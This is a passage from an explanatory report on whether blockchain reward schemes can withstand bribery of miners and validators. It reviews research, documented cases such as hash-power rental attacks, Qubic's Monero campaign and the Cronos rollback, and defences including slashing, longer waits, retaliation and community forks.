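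Smaller bribes don't reliably work. Suppose the attacker offers each node $50,000. If all the others stay silent, a node can earn $99,000 by alerting instead. If all the others alert, there is almost nothing to share, so a node does better by staying silent and keeping $49,000 after the penalty. The nodes therefore can't all settle on the same choice, and in equilibrium they alert with some probability. Mouallem and colleagues prove that the bribes the attacker expects to pay are then at least λ*n*(*n* − 1) times the probability that nobody alerts. An attacker who stands to gain less than $9.9 million from silence therefore can't expect to make a profit.

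No design with the same penalties and reward can do much better. The most that a node could collect for an alert is everyone else's penalty plus the operator's reward *c*, and it would also avoid its own penalty. A bribe of λ*n* + *c* is therefore always enough, so the attacker never needs more than

λ*n*² + *cn* = $10.1 million.

These figures assume that the nodes choose at the same time and that none can prove its choice to anyone before the deadline. A briber could show such proof to the other nodes to persuade them. Mouallem and colleagues offer two ways to arrange this. One requires every transaction to take exactly the same time to reach the chain, which real networks don't guarantee. The other uses trusted hardware that keeps each choice sealed until the deadline.

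A third design needs neither. The nodes take turns, and the first to alert collects the penalties of all the nodes that stayed silent before it. The attacker must therefore pay later nodes more, for a total of λ*n*(*n* − 1)/2, or $4.95 million. This design puts at most one transaction on the chain, but an alert may take as many turns as there are nodes. The delay matters if the attacker can profit from it alone, although its cost to the attacker also grows with the square of the number of turns.

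The square in these formulas depends on each node having a different owner. Suppose ten owners run ten nodes each. An owner who alerts collects only the other 90 penalties, or $90,000, so the attacker can silence all ten owners for $900,000 instead of $9.9 million.

The same trick is hard to apply to double-spending. One node can defeat an attempt to suppress an alert, so the contract can award that node everyone else's penalties. A double-spend needs only a third of the power, or two thirds if the attackers also want to escape punishment, so one validator's refusal usually won't stop it. Mouallem and colleagues also assume that the blockchain that records the alerts is trustworthy. Validators who reached the monopoly threshold could censor alerts just as they could censor evidence against themselves, so an alert about their attack would have to go to a chain they don't control.

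## Have miners taken outside payments in practice?

Miners and validators accept money from outside the protocol every day, but nearly all of it pays for things the rules allow. Users pay mining pools to include a transaction, and specialist firms pay Ethereum's validators for the right to fill their blocks. Attackers have also bought hash power to overturn payments on small coins. Cases of someone paying a large chain's existing miners to break its rules are much harder to find.

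### Private fees on Bitcoin

Bitcoin transactions normally wait in a public queue, the mempool, and miners pick the ones with the highest fees. Bitcoin Optech's *Out-of-band fees* describes how someone whose transaction is stuck can instead pay a miner out of band to include it. This breaks no rule, because miners can choose which valid transactions go into their blocks.

Messias and colleagues examined the practice in a 2021 paper, *Selfish & Opaque Transaction Ordering in the Bitcoin Blockchain*. Messias's later thesis, *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024), calls these payments dark fees and reports that many large pools offered faster confirmation on their websites in exchange for them. BitMEX Research looked for signs of dark fees by comparing the fees in real blocks with those that a block built by its own software would have earned, since a pool that passes up high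 fees may be earning money elsewhere. According to No BS Bitcoin's *Miner Fee Gathering Capability*, BitMEX found no recent increase in the gap and no evidence that such payments were a major concern.

In *Private Settlement in Blockchain Systems*, Lehar and Moravvej-Hamedani (2024) looked for transactions that skipped the mempool, whatever their fee. They recorded the mempool every minute and compared the records with more than 100 million settled transactions, of which 5.88% were missing from the records. The users behind the missing transactions sent about 16 times as many transactions as ordinary users, yet an average of only 1.02 different miners per user confirmed them, compared with 9.73 for ordinary users. Minute-by-minute records can miss a transaction that a miner confirms within seconds, but chance would spread such cases over many miners. The figures therefore suggest standing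 arrangements between a user and one miner.

These users paid about 20% less in fees. Lehar and Moravvej-Hamedani explain the discount as a kind of insurance. Suppose a block brings in fees of either 5 or 0, with equal probability, and a miner who gets 0 from every block in a month needs an emergency loan that costs 10. A miner who finds two blocks a month would accept as little as a guaranteed 1.25 per block instead of the average of 2.5, while one who finds five would want at least 2.44. Small miners should therefore offer the largest discounts, and they were more active in this market. The 20% figure covers only fees paid on the blockchain, so some users may have paid more by other means.

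*Who Sets Bitcoin's Mempool Policy?* (Kumar, 2026) covers only one kind of private business, transactions carrying more data than Bitcoin's standard software would pass on before October 2025. Only two pools mined them in volume: F2Pool and MARA, which runs a service called Slipstream that takes transactions directly from users. From January 2024 the two pools mined about 20,500 of these transactions, which brought in 0.242% of their fee income over the last 15 months of that period. A transaction that a pool takes privately looks the same on the blockchain as any other, so some of these may have arrived through the few computers with looser settings.

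### Ethereum's market for blocks

On Ethereum, traders can profit from the order of transactions. For example, a trader who knows that a large purchase is about to push up a price can buy just before it. Lehar and Parlour found that Ethereum's miners collected over a million dollars a day from giving some transactions priority (cited in Lehar and Moravvej-Hamedani). *Demystifying Private Transactions and Their Impact in PoW and PoS Ethereum* (2025) describes users who sent transactions through private channels and paid miners directly, on top of the usual fees. Some were attackers who wanted to keep well-meaning rescuers from acting before them.

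Since Ethereum moved to proof of stake, an organised market has grown up around its validators. Firms called builders assemble whole blocks. Users pay the builders, either through priority fees or through direct transfers, and Greenfield Capital's *The State of Ethereum Block Building Since 2024* (2026) adds the two together because they serve the same purpose. The builders then bid for the right to have their block used:

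1. Each builder sends a block and a bid to a relay, a go-between that both sides trust.
2. The relay shows the validator whose turn it is a summary of the block and the bid, but not the transactions, which the validator could otherwise copy.
3. The validator signs the summary with the best bid.
4. The relay publishes the full block, which includes the payment to the validator.

Validators receive these payments by running extra software that isn't part of Ethereum's protocol. The payments aren't bribes, because a validator may propose any valid block. But they show that validators will install outside software that earns them more, and Soóki-Tóth and colleagues expect them to do the same for bribes.

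An upgrade called Glamsterdam would bring the market into the protocol, which would then handle the builder's bid and payment. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* (2026), the upgrade went live on one test network, Sepolia, on October 6, 2026, but on October 22 the Foundation postponed the trial on a second, Hoodi. Developers have since set the Hoodi trial for December 15. EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reports that the date for the main Ethereum network is still open. Builders and validators will still be able to make private deals alongside the official market.

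Another blockchain, Solana, reduced the incentive for side deals by changing its fee rule. It used to destroy half of every priority fee and give the validator the rest, so a user and a validator could both gain from a private payment, as with the shared fees in FruitChains. Kubinec reports in *Solana validators take aim at side deals* that a proposal to let validators keep the whole fee passed with 77% approval.

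### Hash power bought for attacks on small coins

Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Spend Counterattacks*, compiled the known double-spends carried out with a majority of the hash power. They found none against Bitcoin or Ethereum since 2015. The larger ones on smaller coins were:

| Coin | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Gold | May 2018 | $17.5 million |
| Zencash | June 2018 | $600,000 |
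| Vertcoin | October 2018 | $100,000 |
| Ethereum Classic | January 2019 | $1.1 million |
| Litecoin Cash | July 2019 | $50,000 |
| Bitcoin Gold | January and February 2020 | $190,000 |

After the 2018 attacks, Bitcoin Gold's developers switched to a different hash function so that attackers could no longer use hash power collected for the old one. In January 2020, attackers replaced about 15 blocks at a time, slightly more than the 12 that the exchange Binance required customers to wait for. Binance then raised the requirement to 20.

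Since a winning attacker gets most of the money back in block rewards, the net cost of an attack in the model of Moroz and colleagues is only

(rental premium + fall in the coin's price) × blocks replaced × reward per block.

Suppose each block is worth $200, the attacker's demand for machines pushes up the rent by 20%, and the attack lowers the coin's price by 5%. Replacing 15 blocks then costs $750. The attack works only if the attacker can rent enough machines. In February 2020, the online marketplace NiceHash offered about 0.5% of Bitcoin's hash power and 2% of Ethereum's, but 70 times the hash power of a small coin called Expanse.

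*Majority is Not Required* (2023) reports that attackers rented hash power from NiceHash to attack Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic in 2020 and stole millions of dollars. Moroz and colleagues say only that the availability of rented machines is a likely reason for the attacks. Nobody has identified the attackers. The machines' owners may not have known what they were helping to do, since someone who rents out a machine on a marketplace does not choose what it mines. In November 2026, by contrast, attackers hijacked mining machines, stealing computing power instead of paying for it.

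### Qubic's campaign against Monero

Qubic, whose 2025 campaign used selfish mining, recruited miners more openly. It advertised a "51% takeover", so miners could know what they were joining. Qubic sold the Monero they mined and used the money to pay them bonuses and to buy back its own token, QUBIC, which supported the token's price. The miners' reward therefore depended on a different coin from the one they were mining.

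Monero's blocks don't reveal who mined them, so Lee and Kim identified Qubic's blocks by combining patterns in the data, records kept by Monero volunteers, and keys that Qubic published after each week. They attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks to Qubic, or 23.4%. In the ten periods with the clearest signs of selfish mining, its share averaged 28.3%. Its share came close to 50% or briefly exceeded it in some hours, but never reached 51% over a whole day or week.

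Hourly figures are weak evidence that a miner holds a majority of the hash power. Monero produces about 30 blocks an hour, so a miner with a steady 35% of the hash power would find more than half of them in about 3% of hours by luck.

The campaign disrupted Monero. Abandoned branches are normally one block long, but during Qubic's busiest periods they became longer and more frequent. Qubic also lost more than 1,200 of its own blocks. Over the ten periods and the gaps between them, it ended up with 11,045 blocks on the main chain, 4% fewer than the 11,505 that Lee and Kim would expect from honest mining. From August 1 to October 17, Monero's price fell by only 1%, while QUBIC's fell by 43%. The campaign may still have had some publicity value for Qubic.

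Of the documented cases, this one comes closest to a bribe, because miners with about a quarter of the hash power accepted a reward linked to an outside token and their work went into breaking Monero's rules. It is unknown how many of them cared about the attack and how many just chose a pool that paid well. Ordinary computer processors can mine Monero, so these miners had little to lose if the coin collapsed, unlike the owners of Bitcoin's specialised machines.

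### The plan to reverse the Binance theft

In May 2019, thieves took about 7,000 bitcoins, worth $40 million, from Binance. Jeremy Rubin, a Bitcoin developer, suggested paying miners to undo the theft. On a fork that began before the theft, the coins would still belong to Binance, which could sign them over to the miners of the new blocks. Binance would not recover the coins, but it would lose nothing more, and the thieves would lose what they stole.

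The stolen coins looked like enough to pay miners to reverse the theft. In posts collected in FXStreet's *Binance decides NOT to pursue the re-org approach. Twitter reacts* (2019), the developer Jimmy Song counted 58 blocks to replace, with rewards of 725 bitcoins. Spread over 59 new blocks, the stolen coins would have added about 119 bitcoins to each, more than nine times the ordinary reward. But the offer was quickly losing value as the number of blocks to replace grew. CoinDesk's *What a Bitcoin 'Reorg' Is* (2019) quotes another developer, Udi Wertheimer, who calculated that a day of mining paid 1,800 bitcoins, so undoing four days would cost more than the amount stolen.

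Miners would also have been paid only if the fork won, so each would have needed to believe that the fork had roughly a one in ten chance or better. Because the fork had 58 blocks to make up, each would have had to believe that most other miners would join.

Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, publicly considered the idea and dropped it within a day, after consulting several people, including Jihan Wu, a co-founder of the mining company Bitmain. Zhao's main reasons were that it might damage Bitcoin's credibility and split its network and community, which he thought outweighed $40 million of revenge. He added that it would have been hard to carry out anyway, because most miners would not "centralize" for that amount.

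Emin Gün Sirer, co-author of the original paper on selfish mining, argues in Bloomberg's *Binance CEO Spurs Outcry by Suggesting Blockchain Rollback* that Bitcoin's history depends on the word of a small group of miners. The investor Ari Paul, whom Adaptive Analysis quotes, thought that paying miners to reverse a theft would make financial sense if the theft were larger, such as the 117,000 bitcoins once stolen from the exchange Bitfinex. Undoing three days of blocks in 2019 would have cost about 5,400 bitcoins. Nobody tested either view, because Binance never made miners an offer.

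### Why are documented bribes so rare?

Zhang and colleagues predict that rational miners would join a bribery contract. This has been neither confirmed nor refuted in practice, since there is no known case of miners on a major chain receiving such an offer and turning it down. The rarity of bribes is therefore better evidence that few people offer them than that miners would refuse them.

Coordination is probably easier than it sounds, because a few pools direct most of Bitcoin's hash power. Kumar reports that AntPool and eight other pools appear to build their blocks from the same template or a very similar one. By Kumar's counts, these nine pools mined about 31% of the blocks between June 2024 and November 2026, though one of them, Luxor, may not belong to the group.

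The technical work is a bigger obstacle. Moroz and colleagues point out that a double-spend probably requires custom pool software. In Kumar's data, pools with half of the hash power began accepting transactions with very low fees 43 days before the standard software made it the default. This took only a change of settings and raised their revenue by about 0.03%. Rules that required new code and paid almost nothing took 8 to 20 months to reach half of the hash power. Pools might likewise ignore a small bribe if collecting it required new code, but they are unlikely to ignore a large one.

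Thieves also have easier targets. The double-spends that Moroz and colleagues list total about $19.5 million, while *The Wall Street Journal* counted more than $1.5 billion stolen between 2014 and 2018, mostly without attacking a blockchain's consensus. Exchanges ask large customers for identification, so a double-spender risks prosecution.

A victim might also retaliate by renting hash power to restore the original payment. In the model of Moroz and colleagues, each round of fighting lowers the coin's value, and the victim fights longer than the attacker because giving up would also damage its reputation. If $10,000 is at stake and each round destroys a tenth of it, an attacker who knows that the victim's reputation is worth more than $1,000 doesn't attack. Four of the Bitcoin Gold double-spends in February 2020 appear to have been counterattacks, but the possibility of retaliation had not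 prevented the original attacks.

The effect of miners' own stake in the coin is harder to assess. Bitcoin's miners have the most to lose from an attack, but an attacker also can't rent enough machines, and either could explain why Bitcoin has been safe. A coin's price doesn't always collapse after an attack. Bitcoin Gold fell after the attack in May 2018 but rose after the one in January 2020, and Litecoin Cash stayed roughly stable. Both coins were small, so Bitcoin might react differently. Pool members have acted to protect Bitcoin at least once. When the pool GHash.io passed 51% of the hash power in 2014, its users threatened to leave, and it promised to stay below 40%.

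Altruism can't be the whole explanation. Schär, Thürkauf and Yermack (2026), in *Unruly by Design*, studied Bitcoin data from 2017 to 2025 and found that attempts to replace an earlier block were associated with large differences in fees between neighbouring blocks. This correlation can't prove that a particular fork was deliberate, but it suggests that some miners break the rules when it is profitable. The miners who joined Qubic are further evidence of this. But about three quarters of Monero's hash power never joined, and whatever the miners' reasons, that many refusals would be enough to defeat most of the attacks in the theoretical literature.

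Some bribes could go undetected, but not the most damaging ones. Accidental forks are usually one or two blocks deep, while the attackers of Litecoin Cash replaced 40 to 100 blocks at a time, which anyone watching the network could see. Bribes for less conspicuous actions could easily escape notice, because a pool paid to leave out a transaction looks like one that never received it, and an Ethereum validator paid to vote for an older block looks like one with a slow connection.

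## What is an internal incentive guarantee still worth?

No reward scheme can rule out bribes, but there are few known cases of anyone bribing a large chain's miners. In response, some researchers would perfect the reward scheme, some would add penalties, and others would rely on something outside the protocol.

### Should designers count on rational miners?

Sliwinski and Wattenhofer argue that a protocol remains in danger until someone proves that breaking its rules can't be profitable. Bitcoin supports their point, since Eyal and Sirer's analysis of selfish mining came five years after Nakamoto's paper. They also distrust altruism, because Bitcoin mining brought in more than $10 billion a year when they wrote and they expected professional miners to protect their investments. Nakamoto required honest miners to hold most of the hash power, and Sliwinski and Wattenhofer say that under their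 scheme those miners need only be rational.

Zhang and colleagues reject this substitution and say that rationality assumptions give "a false sense of security". Suppose 10% of the hash power is honest, 80% is rational and 10% belongs to an attacker. Without a bribe, the rational miners in a scheme with a proved incentive guarantee follow the rules, and the attacker fails. If they are offered a large enough bribe and believe it will be paid, 90% of the hash power attacks. Under Nakamoto's original condition, this chain would have counted as unsafe from the start.

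Ford and Böhme accept only a "weak rationality" assumption, in which rewards attract people to the system and most of them then behave honestly. The rewards help the system grow, but its security depends on most participants being honest.

Karakostas and colleagues take a middle position. Bribes are hard to detect, especially when paid outside the blockchain, so they prefer penalties that don't depend on detecting them. In their model, deposits restore the honest equilibrium if no bribe exceeds the validator's deposit, no validator can attack alone, and the offence leaves proof.

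Chung and Liu-Zhang answer that deposits work in ordinary finance because the bank, not the borrower, seizes them. In proof of stake, the offenders may control the process that punishes them. Chung and Liu-Zhang therefore look to "social" slashing, in which a vote, a court or a new fork imposes the loss. In Gans and Halaburda's model, a majority attacker profits from fees alone, and they conclude that what regulates a network's security is "purely external".

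### What the guarantee buys

Ford and Böhme are right that a designer should not count rational miners as honest. But a good reward scheme is still useful to a designer who follows this advice, because an honest majority does not stop selfish mining.

On Bitcoin, a pool with a third of the hash power can use selfish mining to raise its share of the rewards from 33% to about 38%, if half of the other miners pick its block in a tie. The protocol then pays the pool about 15 extra bitcoins for every hundred blocks on the chain. In Sliwinski and Wattenhofer's scheme, with the penalty of 0.01 block rewards per conflict used earlier, hiding a block while others find three costs the pool 0.03 block rewards. If the pool did this with all 33 of its blocks in every hundred, it would lose about 3 bitcoins at Bitcoin's current reward.

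The scheme therefore removes the incentive to deviate for any miner who isn't being bribed. A briber would have to pay at least those 3 bitcoins, which is very little for disrupting a third of the blocks over some 17 hours. The designer can't raise this minimum much because of accidental forks.

Other protections cover different threats. In the table, sabotage means an attack by someone who has bet against the coin.

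| Protection | Selfish mining by a minority | Bribed double-spend | Bribed censorship | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved reward scheme | Makes it unprofitable | Sets a low minimum bribe | Adds nothing to the lost fee | Sets a low minimum cost |
| Slashing | No effect, as hiding a block leaves no proof | Raises the bribe to the deposit if validators expect the attack to fail | No effect, as there is no proof | Same as for a double-spend |
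| Miners' own coins and machines | Weak, as the price may not fall | Raises the bribe, but less for small miners | Weak, as few people notice | Raises the bribe, but the price fall is the saboteur's profit |
| Longer waits | No effect | Raise the cost | No effect | Little effect |
| Counter-payment or retaliation | No effect | Works if the victim can outbid or outlast the attacker | Little effect | Weak, as the saboteur may have more at stake |
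| Community-led fork | Unlikely | Can restore the payment | Possible if people can identify the censors | Can limit the damage |
| Prosecution | Unlikely | Works if the attacker is identifiable | Works on known pool operators | Works if the attacker is identifiable |
| Honest majority | Does not stop it | Stops it if sellers wait long enough | Stops lasting censorship | Stops attacks that need a majority |

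### Waiting longer

A seller can wait for more blocks before handing over the goods. In the earlier example based on the model of Moroz and colleagues, an attacker with rented machines paid a net $50 for each replaced block. At that rate, Binance's increase from 12 to 20 blocks for Bitcoin Gold would raise the cost of an attack from $600 to $1,000. Protecting a payment of $35,000, the average of the two double-spends in January 2020, would take 700 blocks, or nearly five days at ten minutes each.

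If the extra demand doesn't raise the rent and the coin's price doesn't fall, the net cost is zero, so no waiting period is long enough.

Waiting works better against Judmayer and colleagues' Pay-To-Win contract, which compensates the miners of every replaced block. By their formula, at today's reward, each additional block a seller waits costs the attacker about 6 more bitcoins, so a wait of 100 blocks raises the cost from 38 bitcoins to about 614. But waiting protects only sellers, and it does not stop Gans and Halaburda's attacker, who earns extra fees without double-spending and can continue indefinitely.

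### Paying miners to stay

A victim who notices the bribe can bid against it. According to *Novel bribery mining attacks in the bitcoin system* (2023) and *BM-PAW* (2024), this should make bribery unprofitable, but according to *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach*, it is not certain to work.

Counter-bribing by victims is least likely to work when one fork has many victims. An attacker who reverses payments of 10 bitcoins to each of 20 sellers can spend up to 200 bitcoins, while no seller would spend more than 10. Any seller who did pay would also protect the other 19, so each has a reason to let someone else pay.

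Both papers on bribery mining add that miners who take bribes today may be the victims tomorrow, and so have a long-term reason to refuse. That reason is weak for a small miner, because refusing hardly changes how common bribery becomes.

### Retaliation

Moroz and colleagues model a victim's retaliation with rented hash power as a war of attrition, a game in which two players fight over a single prize and both become worse off the longer they fight.

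Suppose an attacker double-spends $10,000 against an exchange. The two sides take turns, and the attacker moves first. Each attack or counterattack costs whoever makes it $2,500 and reduces the value of the disputed coins by $1,000. The attacker is anonymous and can stop at no cost, but an exchange that gives up loses $1,500 in reputation.

| Move | Made by | Value of the coins afterwards | Gain from this move if the other side gives up |
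|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Exchange | $4,000 | $1,500 |
| 7 | Attacker | $3,000 | $500 |
| 8 | Exchange | $2,000 | −$500 |
| 9 | Attacker | $1,000 | −$1,500 |

The attacker would never make move 9. The exchange would make move 8, because losing $500 is better than losing $1,500. The attacker therefore knows the exchange will answer move 7, so making it would waste $2,500. The same reasoning applies to every earlier move, so the attacker never starts. Without the loss of reputation, the exchange would not make move 8. The attacker would then have the last profitable move, and the exchange would give up after the first attack.

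Moroz and colleagues prove that the game between attacker and victim has a subgame perfect equilibrium with no attack if the victim is the last to have a profitable move.

The result depends on several conditions:

- Each further attack must be less profitable than the one before. This holds if the coin's price falls or if rents rise during the fight, but the price has not fallen after every known attack.
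- Both sides must be able to rent enough hash power. In 2020, nobody could rent enough on the main marketplace to attack Bitcoin, so a victim of bribed Bitcoin miners would have had to bribe miners too.
- The victim must watch the chain and have its software ready. Bonneau thought this too great a burden on people who receive payments, and Moroz and colleagues agree that it is difficult at present.
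- The attacker must not have much more at stake than the victim. If one fork reversed payments of $10,000 to each of ten exchanges, the attacker would win $10,000 worth of coins with move 9, at a cost of $2,500. An exchange acting alone would then give up at once, unless its reputation was worth more than the $2,500 that a counterattack costs.

The early evidence is mixed. Moroz and colleagues found what look like three such fights over Bitcoin Gold in February 2020. Two ended after a single counterattack, and the third lasted four moves. If both sides had known each other's costs, as the model assumes, none of the three should have started.

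### Community-led forks

The people who run a blockchain can agree to discard recent blocks after an attack. On August 30, 2026, an attacker pushed up the price of a rarely traded token and borrowed about $75 million against it from Tectonic, a lending platform on the Cronos blockchain. *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Cronos's validators discarded about 11,000 blocks to reverse the theft. Validators could undo a bribed double-spend in the same way, although this attack did not involve bribery.

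The method has drawbacks, according to White in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft*. Cronos was offline for almost 24 hours. It was easy to stop because it has few validators, and Crypto.com, the exchange that launched it, controls many of them. A group small enough to reverse a theft so quickly can also reverse an honest payment, and an attacker would need to bribe fewer people. Daodu argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum could not do the same.

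A fork also can't recover money that has left the chain. The Tectonic attacker had already moved about $6 million to Ethereum, and a fork couldn't recover a bribe paid on another chain either.

In proof of stake, the community can still take away the attackers' deposits by starting a new fork from a point before they were withdrawn. Chung and Liu-Zhang think that outside authority of this kind may be the only effective remedy once a coalition controls the chain. A proof-of-work community has no deposits to take. It can change the hash function, but this also makes honest miners' specialised machines worthless.

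### Prosecution

Moroz and colleagues suggest that exchanges' identity checks, and other reasons for sender and recipient to trust each other, help explain why very large payments go unchallenged. The largest Bitcoin transaction in their data moved about 157,000 bitcoins, worth $1.37 billion, in May 2019. The sender and recipient may have known each other or been the same person.

But an identity check does not help the police find anonymous miners who took the bribe or a saboteur who never dealt with the exchange. Ford and Böhme add that an attacker can work from a country with weak extradition rules.

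### A core of honest participants

*STAKE* (2026) presents a protocol meant to stop even a colluding majority from double-spending. It needs ⌊*n*/3⌋ + 1 honest participants out of *n*, or 34 out of 100. The paper explains why every protocol needs some honest participants. A large enough coalition can always prevent agreement, so following the rules can never be an equilibrium that withstands every coalition.

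The same share would also make slashing a real threat again. If validators with 34% of the power refuse every bribe, Chung and Liu-Zhang's coalition can't reach the two thirds it needs to be sure of escaping punishment.

Nobody can measure honesty in advance. About three quarters of Monero's hash power stayed out of Qubic's campaign, but those miners might have joined for more money. Sliwinski and Wattenhofer point out that the costs and rewards of mining change over time, so a majority that is honest today may not stay honest. Their theorem also requires most of the hash power to follow the rules, so a proved scheme reduces the temptation to cheat but still depends on an honest majority.

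### What a security claim should state

Chung and Liu-Zhang note that Ethereum's documentation calculates the cost of an attack as the number of staked coins times their price. This calculation leaves out the conditions under which anyone would lose those coins. They want security claims to be based on an analysis of incentives and enforcement instead. A security claim about bribery needs to include at least four things.

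The first is the attacker's budget, including money the attacker only has to hold ready. A P + epsilon attack on six Bitcoin blocks requires about 22 bitcoins in escrow but costs nothing if it works, so a claim that counts only money spent would be misleading.

The claim should also state the gain at stake, including extra fees and profits from bets against the coin as well as the payment the attacker wants to reverse.

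An internal incentive guarantee should specify who can observe the deviation. Karakostas and colleagues require proof that even someone who joins the network later can check, and censoring a transaction leaves no such proof.

Finally, a statement of the guarantee should specify who enforces the penalty, whether the attackers can stop the enforcers, and who else gets hurt. Budish and colleagues call an attack "expensive due to collapse" if honest participants suffer along with the attacker, and "expensive in the absence of collapse" if only the attacker is punished.

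The table applies these questions to Sliwinski and Wattenhofer's scheme and to the earlier example of 100 validators with deposits of $10,000 each.

| | Sliwinski and Wattenhofer's scheme | Slashing with $10,000 deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's budget | Less than 0.03 block rewards for each block hidden while others find three | No more than $10,000 for any validator |
| Gain at stake | Only the protocol's own rewards | Any amount, as long as the bribes stay within the budget |
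| Who can observe the deviation | Everyone, from the references between blocks | Anyone who has the two conflicting signatures |
| Who enforces the penalty | The reward formula, while honest miners hold a majority | Honest validators, if they stay online, messages arrive on time and the offenders hold less than two thirds of the power |

The slashing claim also depends on what validators expect of one another, because much smaller bribes are enough if each expects the attack to succeed anyway.
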